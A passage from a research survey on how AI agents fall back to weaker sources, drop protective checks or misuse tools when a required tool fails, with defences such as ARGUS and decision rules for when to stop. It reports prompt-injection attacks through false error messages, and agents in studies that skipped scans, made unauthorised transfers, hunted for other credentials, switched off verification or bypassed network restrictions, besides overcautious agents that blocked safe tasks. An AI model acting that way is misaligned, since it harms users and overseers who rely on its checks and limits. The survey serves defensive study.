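| Disallowed at least one AI crawler, May 2025 | About 60% | About 9% |
| Average number of AI crawlers named in robots.txt | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| Server refused ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |

Many of these rules concern collecting training data, which doesn't directly affect what an agent finds when it searches. The rules for ChatGPT-User matter more here because OpenAI uses it to fetch pages at a user's request. In May 2025, 45% of reputable sites disallowed it, while fewer than 5% of misinformation sites disallowed any given AI crawler.

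Suppose, using an invented starting mix, that 90 of 100 pages on a subject come from reputable sites and 10 come from misinformation sites. If 45% of the reputable pages and 5% of the misinformation pages become unavailable, misinformation rises from 10% to about 16% of the available pages. The effect could be much larger for a subject that only two or three reputable sites cover.

This calculation assumes that crawlers obey robots.txt, which Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not check. The gap was less clear when they tested server refusals directly. Both kinds of site refused ClaudeBot at almost the same rate, but reputable sites were more likely to refuse both of the Anthropic crawlers tested (16.9% compared with 9.8%). The study therefore shows a large difference in sites' robots.txt rules and a smaller, less consistent difference in what their servers enforce. It did not measure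 the effect on any AI system's answers.

### Fewer refusals and more repeated falsehoods

A chatbot can decline to answer when good sources are missing, but NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that chatbots had largely stopped doing so. In August 2024, the ten leading chatbots it tested declined to answer 31% of prompts about false news claims and repeated the claim in 18% of cases. In August 2025, they declined none and repeated the claim in 35%. NewsGuard attributed the change partly to web search, which lets chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposes them to false pages.

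The share of answers that corrected the false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. In 2024, the chatbots repeated a falsehood in about 26% of the prompts they answered (18 out of every 69). If they had answered every prompt in 2025 with the same accuracy, the rate would have been about 26%. It was 35%, so fewer refusals account for only about half of the increase from 18% of all prompts. The prompts that chatbots declined in 2024 may have been harder, which could explain some of the rest.

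NewsGuard's results don't show how often ordinary users get false answers, because it chose claims it already knew to be false and wrote some of the prompts to imitate a person trying to produce misinformation. The claims also changed between the two audits. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite another NewsGuard report from 2025 that found false information in 28% of answers from 11 models, so the rate varies between tests. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells data to AI companies. The disappearance of refusals depends less on which claims were chosen, and it helps an attacker who supplies a false page.

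### Deliberate seeding or missing information?

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Few people read the sites, and some researchers think their operators publish in bulk so that AI systems will absorb the material, a tactic these researchers call "LLM grooming". In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network in 33% of their answers. Some of the answers linked to the network's pages.

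Later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this explanation in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. The references were concentrated in subjects that reliable sources barely covered, so the researchers concluded that these data voids explained the references better than successful manipulation did.

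The gap between 33% and 5% comes at least partly from the choice of prompts. NewsGuard asked about false claims it knew the network had spread, and some of its prompts treated those claims as true. Alyukov and colleagues used a small set of prompts, so the low rate they found may not hold for other subjects or languages.

A better test would be to ask chatbots about subjects that both the network and reputable outlets cover well. If the chatbots often cited Pravda pages on those subjects, volume alone would seem to give the network influence. If they cited Pravda pages only where reputable coverage was thin, a data void would be the better explanation. The operators might still have filled that void on purpose, but chatbot citations are weak evidence of their intentions.

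Both explanations leave an agent with the same weakness. In a data void, reliable sources are already missing, so an attacker does not need a denial attack to block them. An attacker can also search for voids in advance.

### How well agents judge the pages they find

Falling back to the web would be much less dangerous if agents could recognise unreliable pages. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether they can, using 300 cases and 17 models. They added one unreliable page, written by a language model, to the real search results for a harmless question. They then checked whether the agent's answer had the harmful effect the page was meant to cause, such as spreading misinformation or promoting a product.

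GPT-4.1 mini did worst. The page succeeded against it in 90.5% of cases when software ran one search and gave it the results, 77.8% when it could choose its own searches, and 57.4% with a research system that planned several rounds of searching. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the safest model when models could choose their own searches, but it still failed in 4.6% of cases.

These rates are not estimates of what happens in normal use. Dong and colleagues kept only cases in which the page had already misled a small model, which favours the attacker. They were cautious in other ways, adding only one bad page, putting it last in the results, and including it only in the first search.

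Letting GPT-4.1 mini choose its searches can make a false page less likely to mislead it, but most of this benefit was lost because the model stopped searching too early. The page misled it in about 74% of cases when it could make up to nine searches and choose when to stop, and in about 37% when it had to make all nine. Extra searches help because they give the model other pages to compare with the false one.

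For the same reason, removing good sources triggers the fallback and can also raise the chance of deceiving it, which is *w* in the first section's *d* × *w*. Dong and colleagues found that a bad page succeeded more often when the agent received fewer search results. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found a similar effect with health questions, where hostile documents did much less damage if the model also had helpful ones.

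Warning the model about unreliable pages barely helped. A separate filter that used GPT-4.1 mini to check each page caught 44.2% of the bad ones and cut the attack's success by about half. So the same model could identify many false pages when that was its only task, even though it often relied on such pages when answering questions.

More recent models can still be badly misled by plausible documents. In *DRNOISE* (2026), researchers added a single document, such as a summary or a fact sheet, that gave a plausible but wrong answer. The accuracy of a research agent running GPT-5.4 fell by 48 percentage points, even though the true records were still available through the same search tool. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that research agents adopted false conclusions from credible-looking documents. Checks before and after the research reduced the problem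 but did not eliminate it.

The quality of the search tool also matters. *WildSEEK* (2026) rated the sources that three models retrieved for factual questions and classed 77% of GPT-5.4's as highly credible, compared with 67% for Claude and 63% for Gemini 3.1. Turning search on did not meaningfully improve any model's accuracy. *SourceBench* (2026), which assessed 3,996 sources from 12 systems, found that a DeepSeek model without step-by-step reasoning did better with a good search tool than a reasoning model with a poorer one. A stronger model may therefore not compensate for falling back to a worse search tool. A later section covers limits on what a weak source may authorise, which have the advantage of not depending on the agent's judgement of each page.

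### Relaxing a search that found nothing

An agent can also stay with its trusted source and broaden its search. For example, if the registry has no entry for a supplier's Leeds branch, the accounts agent might search for the supplier's name alone. This is reasonable if the branch doesn't matter, but the broader search may return a different company with a similar name.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle this problem in a less hostile setting in *HoosierHelp*. Seven models helped simulated users search a database of 3,971 social services in Indiana. In half of the 240 conversations, no service met the user's first set of conditions. The user would accept an alternative, such as another day, but mentioned it only if the agent asked.

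Every model did worse when no service matched the first conditions. GPT-5.4 chose the right service in 72.5% of conversations with an initial match and 55.8% of those without one. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the highest score when there was a match, 85.0%, but fell to 38.3% when there was none. Some agents gave up after the empty result. Others broadened the search too far or dropped earlier conditions when they tried again.

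An agent could also make the correct final choice after a faulty search. Across all the conversations, GPT-5.4 chose the right service 64.2% of the time but searched with exactly the right conditions only 38.8% of the time. Li and colleagues regard this as risky because a missing condition can affect whether a person is eligible or has the right documents. In the accounts example, an attacker could register a company with a name similar to the supplier's and benefit if the agent dropped the condition that distinguished the two. *HoosierHelp* did not test attacks, but its results suggest that agents should ask someone before relaxing a condition that identifies the person or company they are looking for.

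### Substituting another tool for the required one

Sometimes the user or the task requires a particular source, and no substitute is acceptable. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stop in such situations. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks, with a single difference between the two tasks in each pair. The agent should complete one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. It scored on a pair only if it handled both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acted or always refused would score zero.

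Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. The models averaged 45.7% overall and about 56% on critical tool failures, one of the eight categories. In that category, GPT-5.5 scored highest with 76.1%, DeepSeek V3.2 scored lowest with 25.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 49.2%.

Some of the low scores reflect trouble with the ordinary version of the task. In pairs where the model had completed the ordinary version, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 stopped correctly after every tool failure, while DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 31% of cases. These figures are approximate because each category had only 30 to 39 pairs and each model attempted each task once.

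Agents were much worse at stopping when two sources disagreed. They averaged 28% on conflicting evidence, the lowest score of any category, and no model scored above 40%. An agent that has fallen back to the web may face this problem when it finds an account number that contradicts an older record.

In 74% of the failures where the problem appeared only after the task had begun, the agent had already received the warning sign in a tool result and carried on. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 avoided a required verification tool by using another tool. Liu and colleagues call this half-acknowledgement, where a model mentions a restriction and then goes ahead anyway.

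A substitution like this is especially hard to notice if the final answer doesn't name the tool that produced it. A manager who reads "bank details verified" would assume the agent had checked the registry, when the details might have come from a web page. Naming the source in the answer would help, but the name should come from the log of tool calls, since the agent's own account may be wrong.

Tests of agents differ on whether substitution counts as a failure. Kaynar and colleagues counted an agent as successful if it reached the answer by another route, whereas *AGENTABSTAIN* can penalise an agent for doing so. Developers who train agents mainly to complete tasks may therefore make them more likely to replace a source they were required to use. Liu and colleagues found that skill at completing tasks did not predict skill at stopping. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for example, acknowledged that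 a required verification tool was missing and then made unauthorised transfers of $500.

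## How AI agents drop a protective step while working around a failure

An agent that can't complete a required check may finish the task without it instead of looking for a substitute. Ma and colleagues call this a workflow security downgrade. In one of their examples, an agent has to scan a report for sensitive information, confirm that it has permission to share the report, and upload it to an outside service. The scanner is unavailable, so the agent finds an upload tool that works and sends the report unscanned.

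Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who can make the scanner fail temporarily but cannot change the user's request, the tools or the trusted records of completed checks. The attacker doesn't have to write any instructions for the agent. As with browsers that ignore a missing revocation reply, there is no weaker fallback source for the attacker to deceive.

An agent can change its workflow without making it less safe. If a backup service fails before the agent edits a file, the agent can copy the file with an ordinary tool, which preserves the original just as well. If it edits the file before copying it, it uses the same two tools but loses the original. A list of the tools an agent called is therefore not enough to show whether it kept the protection.

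### Faults in scans, backups and access checks

Ma and colleagues tested seven models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba on 12 types of task, four each for file changes, uploads and database queries. Each task required a protective step, such as a backup before a change or an access check before a query. The researchers ran the tasks with working tools, with random faults, and with faults aimed at the protective service. They inspected the files, uploads and queries instead of relying on the agents' accounts. Of 756 runs, 747 ended normally.

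| Faults | Runs that ended normally | Runs that lacked a required protection | Runs where the agent dropped protection after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 251 | 33.5% | Not applicable |
| Random | 247 | 37.2% | 9 (3.6%) |
| Aimed at the protective service | 249 | 49.4% | 41 (16.5%) |

In 39 of the 50 downgrades after a fault, the agent still completed the task. A manager who only checked that the report had arrived would see nothing wrong.

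The first row matters as much as the last, because agents left out a required protection in a third of the runs where every tool worked. Targeted faults raised that rate by about 16 percentage points. The gap between random and targeted faults is hard to interpret because agents did not encounter the two kinds equally often.

The effect varied widely between models. Targeted faults raised the rate of lost protection by 58.3 percentage points for Qwen Plus, 27.8 for GPT-4o mini and 22.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The other four models showed no clear increase, but not all of them were safe. DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36 targeted runs, while GPT-4.1 mini worked without protection from the start in 25 of 36, so it had little left to drop when a fault occurred. Several of the models date from 2024 or 2025, and each model attempted each type of task only three times per condition.

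### Clear errors and signed evidence

Ma and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether agents dropped the protection because they didn't understand that the check had failed. Across four models and 1,296 runs, they changed how the protective service reported its failure. A clear error message made almost no difference overall. Agents dropped the protection in 43 of 143 runs when the service reported a failure, 44 of 143 when it reported an incomplete result, and 48 of 142 when it reported an unknown status.

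In some runs the agent could also use a signature-checking tool to see whether the protection was in place. When the status was unknown, the tool cut DeepSeek Flash's downgrades from 6 in 36 runs to none. It didn't help GPT-4o mini, which had 12 downgrades in 36 runs in one condition and 13 in 34 in the other. In 68 runs, agents carried on with an unprotected operation after the tool returned a genuine negative result.

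Agents can request several tool calls at once, so an upload might already have been under way when the scan failed. Ma and colleagues ruled this out because every downgrade followed a response the model wrote after receiving the failure.

Longer outages helped the attack against one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose downgrades rose from 7 to 16 to 20 in 36 runs as the number of consecutive failures increased from one to three. Qwen Plus showed no such trend, with 13, 10 and 11 downgrades. With three failures, all 11 of its downgrades came after the first failure, so a single brief outage would have been enough.

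These results and those of *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, in which a model that received an explicit error reported it honestly, can both be true. An agent can report a failure honestly and still skip the protective step. For example, it might write "the scan failed, so I uploaded the report without it" after sending out an unscanned report. Ma and colleagues' results don't show how often the agents admitted to skipping a step.

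The tasks also differed in that the model couldn't finish the fabrication test without the failed tool, whereas an upload tool works without a scan. The accounts agent can likewise pay without the registry, and an honest report afterwards would not undo the payment.

### How ARGUS attaches conditions to effects

Ma and colleagues' proposed defence, ARGUS, moves the decision out of the model. The company that runs the agent lists the conditions, called obligations, that must hold before each sensitive effect, such as an upload or a payment. For the accounts agent, one obligation might be that a trusted record links the account number to the supplier. Because obligations don't prescribe a tool, this one applies however the agent arranges the payment.

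When the agent proposes an action, ARGUS works out which obligations are still unmet:

*U* = { *o* ∈ *O*(*P*, *a*, *s*) : *E* contains no valid evidence for *o* in state *s* }

*P* is the company's list of rules, *a* is the proposed action, *s* is the current state of the files, accounts and permissions, and *E* is the evidence collected so far. *O* gives the obligations that apply to the action. *O* does not depend on the agent's plan or the failed tool, so neither replanning nor an outage can remove an obligation. If a scan fails, it remains an unmet obligation, but a valid permission to upload still counts.

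ARGUS ties each piece of evidence to what the agent checked. For an upload, it ties the evidence to the person the agent acts for, the file's location, a digital fingerprint of its contents, and the destination. If the agent edits the file after scanning it, the fingerprint changes and the scan no longer counts. ARGUS also needs more evidence than a call to a protective tool. To confirm a backup, for example, it looks for a separate, byte-for-byte copy of the original file.

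The agent can then propose a way to recover. For files and uploads, ARGUS tries out the plan on copies and checks the obligations before each simulated step. For example, it accepts a plan that copies a file before editing it and rejects one that does the reverse. ARGUS gives each plan that passes a single-use identifier tied to the state in which it tested the plan. The simulation produces no real evidence, so a simulated scan can't authorise a real upload.

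ARGUS checks again when the agent carries out the plan. If a file or permission has changed since the test, ARGUS rejects the plan as out of date. It also verifies the obligations immediately before each effect, even when the agent calls a tool without submitting a plan. Switching to another upload tool therefore doesn't avoid the check, as long as that tool also goes through ARGUS.

Ma and colleagues tested this last stage in 448 scripted cases, some of which involved payments. Raising a payment fee from 20 to 21 cancelled the earlier approval, even though the new fee was within the permitted limit. In 112 cases, the authorisation changed or became unavailable between planning and execution. A version of ARGUS that didn't recheck the authorisation allowed all 112 operations, and a version that rechecked it rejected all of them. In 16 of these cases, the authorisation service was down. The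 rechecking version therefore fails closed, so an attacker who can block the service can stop the work.

### Blocking a task or helping to finish it

The main test of ARGUS used four models and 864 runs. It compared agents with no defence, agents behind a gate that blocked unprotected operations, and agents that had both the gate and guidance. Agents lost a required protection 97 times without the gate and never in the 576 runs scheduled with it.

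A working gate should produce zero losses, because it refuses every operation whose obligations are unmet. The result shows that the software worked in the test, but not that a company has thought of every obligation or connected every tool. For example, an upload tool that someone forgot to connect would bypass ARGUS.

The completion rates are more informative, because a gate can also prevent losses by stopping all work. When the protective service failed, Qwen Plus without a defence completed 30 of 36 tasks but used the required protection in only seven. GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35.

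The guidance listed the unmet conditions and ways to meet them with tools the agent already had. In one database task, the first access check came back incomplete, and the agent with guidance used an equivalent check and a restricted, read-only view of the data. Not every model benefited as much. DeepSeek V4 Pro had little room to improve because it already finished nearly everything under blocking, Qwen Plus gained less, and GPT-4o mini's gain could still be due to chance.

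Plan testing, the most elaborate part of ARGUS, probably contributed little to these gains. The software accepted only 23 plans in the whole experiment, and agents carried out 21 of them. A simpler gate with useful error messages might achieve much of the improvement, although Ma and colleagues did not test one separately.

### Reaching for a more powerful tool

An agent can also lose protections by switching to a tool with more authority than the task needs. Suppose it has to record that an employee has a new manager. The ordinary personnel tool validates the change, notifies people and writes an audit log. If that tool returns a temporary error, the agent may write directly to the employee database, which makes the same change without validating it.

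*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 such scenarios. Each scenario offers three standard tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task. The standard tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions. The researchers counted how often an agent used a more powerful tool within five turns and before trying all three standard ones.

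Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 stayed below 10%, but its choices suggest that errors drive the behaviour. It chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after two in 35.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark on eight models and added a control in which nothing failed. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios when there were no errors. When there were errors, it used one before trying every standard tool in 56.6% of scenarios. Every standard tool worked on the second call, so retrying once would have been enough.

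The original measure misses agents that try each standard tool once and then switch. Kimi K2.5 switched early in 18.0% of scenarios, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%. Parkinson and colleagues found that labelling each tool with its level of privilege mostly delayed the switch. Labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least powerful tool and retry at the same level. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of tasks using only standard tools, up from 18.8%.

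Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely switched, but it completed only 19.9% of tasks when given neither the instruction nor the labels. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Stopping is safer than bypassing the validation, but an attacker could exploit it to delay work by causing a few brief faults.

Rates on this benchmark depend on the test setup. Yang and colleagues reported 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, while Parkinson and colleagues measured 12.9% in a rerun. In the rerun, the model often responded to an error by calling a nonexistent tool, which ended the run before it could choose a powerful tool.

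General safety training doesn't seem to stop agents from using overly powerful tools. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of overly powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's use of such tools from 64.9% to 27.0%.

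That improvement may not carry over to other training methods. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports a rate of 45.2% before its own training and 45.0% after. An added instruction helped the trained model more, lowering its rate to 37.9%, compared with 41.2% for the untrained model.

### Errors that an attacker writes

In the experiments so far, the errors were simulated faults with no hidden instructions, but an attacker who controls a tool can also write its error messages. The "false error" attack in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* is prompt injection presented as a repair step. The tool returns a false error with instructions that the agent must supposedly follow to get a result, and these include a harmful action, such as shutting down an unrelated program.

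The attack succeeded in 39.2% of attempts on average across ten models, which are now at least a year old. The rate ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5 to 85.3% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Another attack that used a false report of failure succeeded against GPT-5 in 75% of attempts. In that test, a tool announced that it was no longer available and named a replacement, which then asked for information it didn't need.

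The false notice of replacement is a downgrade attack without an outage. An attacker who controlled a lookup tool that the accounts agent already used could make it return a notice that it had been retired, directing the agent to a source of the attacker's choice. The attacker must control one of the agent's tools, which is more access than Ma and colleagues' attacker needs.

One defence is to hide the text of errors from the model that decides what to do next. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for systems in which one model plans the work and assigns it to several agents. An agent that fails picks a reason from a fixed list, and the planner receives only that reason and a set of permitted repairs. Any new plan must still follow the original rules on which tools each agent may use and where its results may go.

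With GPT-5.6 Sol, Kaer blocked 92.3% of attacks, compared with 69.8% for an earlier defence and 35.0% for an undefended system. Kaer also completed 64.3% of harmless tasks, ten percentage points more than the earlier defence. A malicious agent can still pick a false reason from the list, or claim success and return false data. Most successful attacks used unverified results, and an additional check on those results raised the share blocked to 96.8%.

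### Treating a refusal as a fault

Agents can also work around errors that are deliberate refusals of access. *AC4A* (2026), which describes an access-control system for agents, treats these denials as part of normal operation. *AgentHeal* (2026) also distinguishes them from network faults, and says web agents should respect a paywall or login page even without being told to.

Agents often run into such limits. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents in restricted environments, 675 of 2,051 trials under a strict security policy included at least one blocked action. Trials in which outgoing network traffic was blocked averaged 10.5 such denials, while trials in which system privileges were denied averaged 1.4. These counts mostly reflect repeated attempts and don't show how many agents looked for a way around the block.

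Some agents look for a way around a failure or restriction. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal incident log. After an authentication error, one agent searched for other credentials instead of asking for permission. Another retried a deployment with verification switched off after a preliminary check failed. Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that an OpenAI agent had bypassed network restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot.

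Telling an agent why its tool call was blocked can help it comply. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that blocks tool calls that break set rules and can tell the agent which requirement it hasn't met. This feedback reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 across five models. The share of cases in which agents then met the requirement, for example by getting the user's confirmation, and completed the action rose from 5.5% to only 9.1%.

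Some requirements should be left to someone other than the agent. If the finance department has frozen a supplier's payments, for example, only that department should lift the freeze. *AC4A* lets the company choose how its agent responds to a denial. In the safer modes, the agent asks the user for permission or skips the action. In the most permissive mode, a language model identifies which permissions the agent lacks and grants them automatically, so an attacker who can mislead that model can get a denied action approved.

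## When to stop and when to continue on a weaker source

If the finance department has frozen a payment, the agent should stop. An unexplained timeout is harder, because either stopping or continuing could turn out to be the mistake. A simple rule is to continue on the fallback if

*q* × *L* < *C*

Here *q* is the probability that an attacker caused the outage, *L* is the loss from acting on false information, and *C* is the cost of stopping. For the accounts agent, *L* is the money the company can't recover after paying the attacker. *C* includes late fees, staff time and damage to the relationship with the supplier. The company incurs *C* every time the agent stops, even if the outage was an accident.

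The rule assumes that every outage an attacker causes succeeds in deceiving the agent, which overstates the danger. If the fallback deceived the agent only half the time, the expected loss would be half as large. The rule also assumes that continuing during an accidental outage does no harm.

### A year of registry outages

The figures in this example are invented. The registry fails 20 times in a year, 19 times by accident and once because of an attacker. A false payment costs the company $50,000, and stopping costs $4,000.

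| | Induced outages | Accidental outages | *q* | *L* | Expected loss from continuing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 | 19 | 5% | $50,000 | $2,500 | Continue |
| After the attacker responds | 5 | 19 | 21% | $50,000 | About $10,400 | Stop |
| With a cap on fallback payments | 5 | 19 | 21% | $10,000 | About $2,100 | Continue |

In the first year, continuing looks right. But an attacker who learns that the agent pays during outages has a reason to cause more of them, and if the attacker causes five, the agent should stop. If the company then limits payments during an outage to $10,000, continuing is cheaper again. Larger invoices still have to wait, so some of the cost of stopping remains.

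The break-even value of *q* is *C*/*L*, which is 8% without the cap and 40% with it. If there are 19 accidental outages a year, it takes two induced outages to push *q* past 8% and 13 to push it past 40%.

### Why last year's outage rate misleads

The first-year calculation assumes that the rate of attacks doesn't depend on what the company does. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint. A person without an umbrella can rely on the forecast, because going out doesn't change the chance of rain. But a driver who wants to speed can't assume a fixed chance of being caught, because the police respond to how people drive. The company's response to a registry failure doesn't change how often accidental outages happen, but it does affect how often attackers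 induce them.

Game theorists study this kind of problem as an inspection game. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines this as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party is following the rules. Here the company inspects by holding a payment until the registry can confirm it. If the company always pays during outages, attackers will cause outages. But if it always holds payments, attackers give up, and the company is then tempted to pay during outages because the remaining ones are all accidents.

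Neither policy is stable, so the equilibrium is a mixture in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. Attackers cause just enough outages for *q* to equal *C*/*L*, or 8%. The company continues just often enough for an attack to break even. If causing an outage costs the attacker $5,000 (another invented figure) and a successful attack brings in $50,000, the company continues in 10% of outages.

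Tsebelis concludes from this kind of model that a higher fine for speeding doesn't reduce speeding in equilibrium, but lets the police patrol less. In the payment example, making outages more expensive to cause would let the company continue more often without reducing the share of outages that are attacks.

With the cap and a 40% threshold, continuing costs less than stopping even if an attacker induces 12 outages a year. Those outages would cost the company $120,000, more than twice what it lost to the single attack in the first year. A cap removes the incentive to steal only if it keeps the attacker's gain below the cost of the attack, which here means a cap below $5,000.

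In *Crime and Punishment*, Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990) debate whether a game played once is the right model, and Bianco argues for a repeated game. His objection applies here too, since both sides can learn from each outage and may never reach an equilibrium. But the basic warning about past attack rates doesn't depend on their reaching one.

The company can do better by committing to a policy in advance. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. The inspector announces a strategy and is bound by it. If the company commits to continuing in slightly fewer than 10% of outages, an attack loses money on average, so a thief who knows the policy has no reason to try. The company must keep the policy after the attacks stop, because software that re-estimated *q* from recent outages would gradually go back to paying, and attacks would become profitable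 again.

### Using evidence about the current outage

The annual rate also leaves out what the agent knows about a particular outage. Suppose one in 20 accidental outages coincides with an invoice that gives new bank details, while every induced outage does. That makes about 0.95 accidental outages with new details and one induced outage in the first year. If the agent sees new details during an outage, *q* is about 51%, not 5%, and the expected loss from paying is about $25,600. The agent should stop, even though it would continue if it used the annual rate.

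If the account number matches last month's copy of the registry, an outside attacker has much less to gain, and the agent can usually pay. Stopping only when the details have changed would delay about two payments in the 20 outages. A thief would find this test hard to avoid, because the money has to go to an account the thief controls.

### The case for refusing by default

All these calculations require an estimate of *q*, which an attacker has good reason to distort, whereas a system that refuses by default doesn't need that estimate.

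Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), recommend "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a system should deny access unless it has a reason to allow it. They argue that people soon notice a design mistake that makes the system refuse legitimate requests, but one that makes it allow forbidden requests may stay hidden. The same is true of payments during an outage. A supplier who hasn't been paid will call, but a payment to the wrong account looks normal until the real supplier asks for the money.

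Saltzer and Schroeder also want designers to be sceptical of systems that reuse the result of an earlier permission check, because the permission may have changed since. This is a reason not to rely on last month's registry entry, at least for deciding whether a supplier is still approved.

### The case against refusing by default

In the same work, Saltzer and Schroeder class denial of use as a security violation, alongside the unauthorised release and modification of information. Always stopping deters thieves, but it lets an attacker who wants to cause disruption stop payments by blocking the registry, without needing a fake invoice. In the example, 25 induced outages would cost the company $100,000. Saltzer and Schroeder present their principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

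Excessive caution also harms legitimate users. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, gave seven models simulated tasks in personnel and computer administration. In 120 scenarios the agent lacked information, confirmation or permission it needed, and in 24 it had everything it needed. When instructed to be cautious, GPT-4o blocked 83.3% of hazardous actions, up from 53.3%, but completed only one of the 24 safe tasks, down from 19.

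This trade-off was avoidable. The same instructions improved both safety and completion with GPT-5.4-mini and both Gemini models. When software outside the model checked each tool call for missing requirements, GPT-4o blocked 90.0% of hazardous actions and completed 91.7% of safe tasks. The completion rates are rough because there were only 24 safe tasks.

An aircraft in flight has no neutral action. A crew that distrusts its satellite position still has to fly somewhere, and circling uses fuel. Even for vehicles that can stop, stopping may be dangerous. The more general rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss:

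expected loss = *q* × (loss if the outage is an attack) + (1 − *q*) × (loss if it is an accident)

Stopping is then one of several options, and it has its own losses in each case. If every source is doubtful, the crew has to use the least doubtful one.

A system can also use different defaults for different actions. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but lets people inside leave. Similarly, an accounts agent that can't reach the registry could refuse to send money but still accept an instruction to freeze a payment.

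### Actions that cannot be undone

*L* depends heavily on whether the action can be reversed. If the bank could recover 90% of the money from a false payment, the loss would fall from $50,000 to $5,000, and continuing would be cheaper even with five induced outages a year. If the bank can't recover the money, a wrong payment is permanent, whereas stopping usually delays a payment only until the next day.

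Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian add that an early irreversible step can limit the corrections available later, so its possible harm includes effects on everything that follows. Liu and colleagues describe agents that were asked to cancel a flight and book another. They cancelled first, then found no suitable replacement, leaving the traveller without a flight. An agent should therefore do the reversible work first. For example, the accounts agent can prepare the payment and get it approved while the registry is down, as long as it doesn't release the money.

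### Waiting and checking

Stopping usually does more harm the longer it lasts. If an invoice is due in ten days, delaying it by an hour does almost no harm and may help to show what caused the outage. If 18 of the 19 accidental outages end within an hour and all five induced ones last longer, an outage that has lasted an hour has a five in six chance of being an attack. The attacker could end the outage sooner, but then the agent would use the registry. Waiting therefore forces the attacker to block the registry for longer, which takes more resources and is easier to notice.

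*AGM* (2026) describes a robot agent that holds, waits and retries when its verification service fails, and never treats a failed query as a verdict. A timeout keeps it from getting stuck forever. If a system proceeds unchecked after such a timeout, an attacker who is blocking the service only has to wait for the timeout to expire. Delay also suits some systems badly, such as an aircraft whose inertial position is drifting.

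The agent can also use the time to check the information another way. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies when an agent should verify stored information before acting on it. In its example, a stored address may be good enough for sending printed documents but not for sending something valuable. As the possible loss rises, the best choice can change from going ahead to checking first, and then to stopping without a check. Checking is pointless at that last stage because even a positive result would be too unreliable to justify the risk.

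For the accounts agent, suppose a phone call to the supplier costs $200 and gives the right answer 95% of the time. These figures are also invented. With five induced outages a year, a call that confirms the bank details reduces the probability of fraud from 21% to

(0.21 × 0.05) / (0.21 × 0.05 + 0.79 × 0.95) ≈ 1.4%

When the possible loss is $50,000, calling and following the answer costs about $1,700 on average, compared with $4,000 for stopping and $10,400 for paying without calling. Calling is the best choice for possible losses between about $5,800 and $274,000. The agent should pay without calling below that range and stop above it.

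The 95% figure applies only if the attacker can't influence the call. If the agent dials a number printed on the fake invoice, the attacker will answer and confirm the details every time.

Wang and colleagues built a gate that makes these decisions and tested it in two simulators with outdated records, but not against an attacker who adapts. In the first simulator, the gate allowed no harmful actions, but it allowed an action in only 44% of cases. In the second, which tested only part of the system, 7.9% of cases ended in a harmful action, compared with 19.0% when agents always went ahead. The gate also reduced task completion from 35.5% to 28.0%. Where the software can't measure the possible loss, a person has to supply it, and a wrong figure shifts the decision without anyone noticing.

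### Asking a person

An agent that can't decide whether to stop or continue can ask a human, but the human may not look closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

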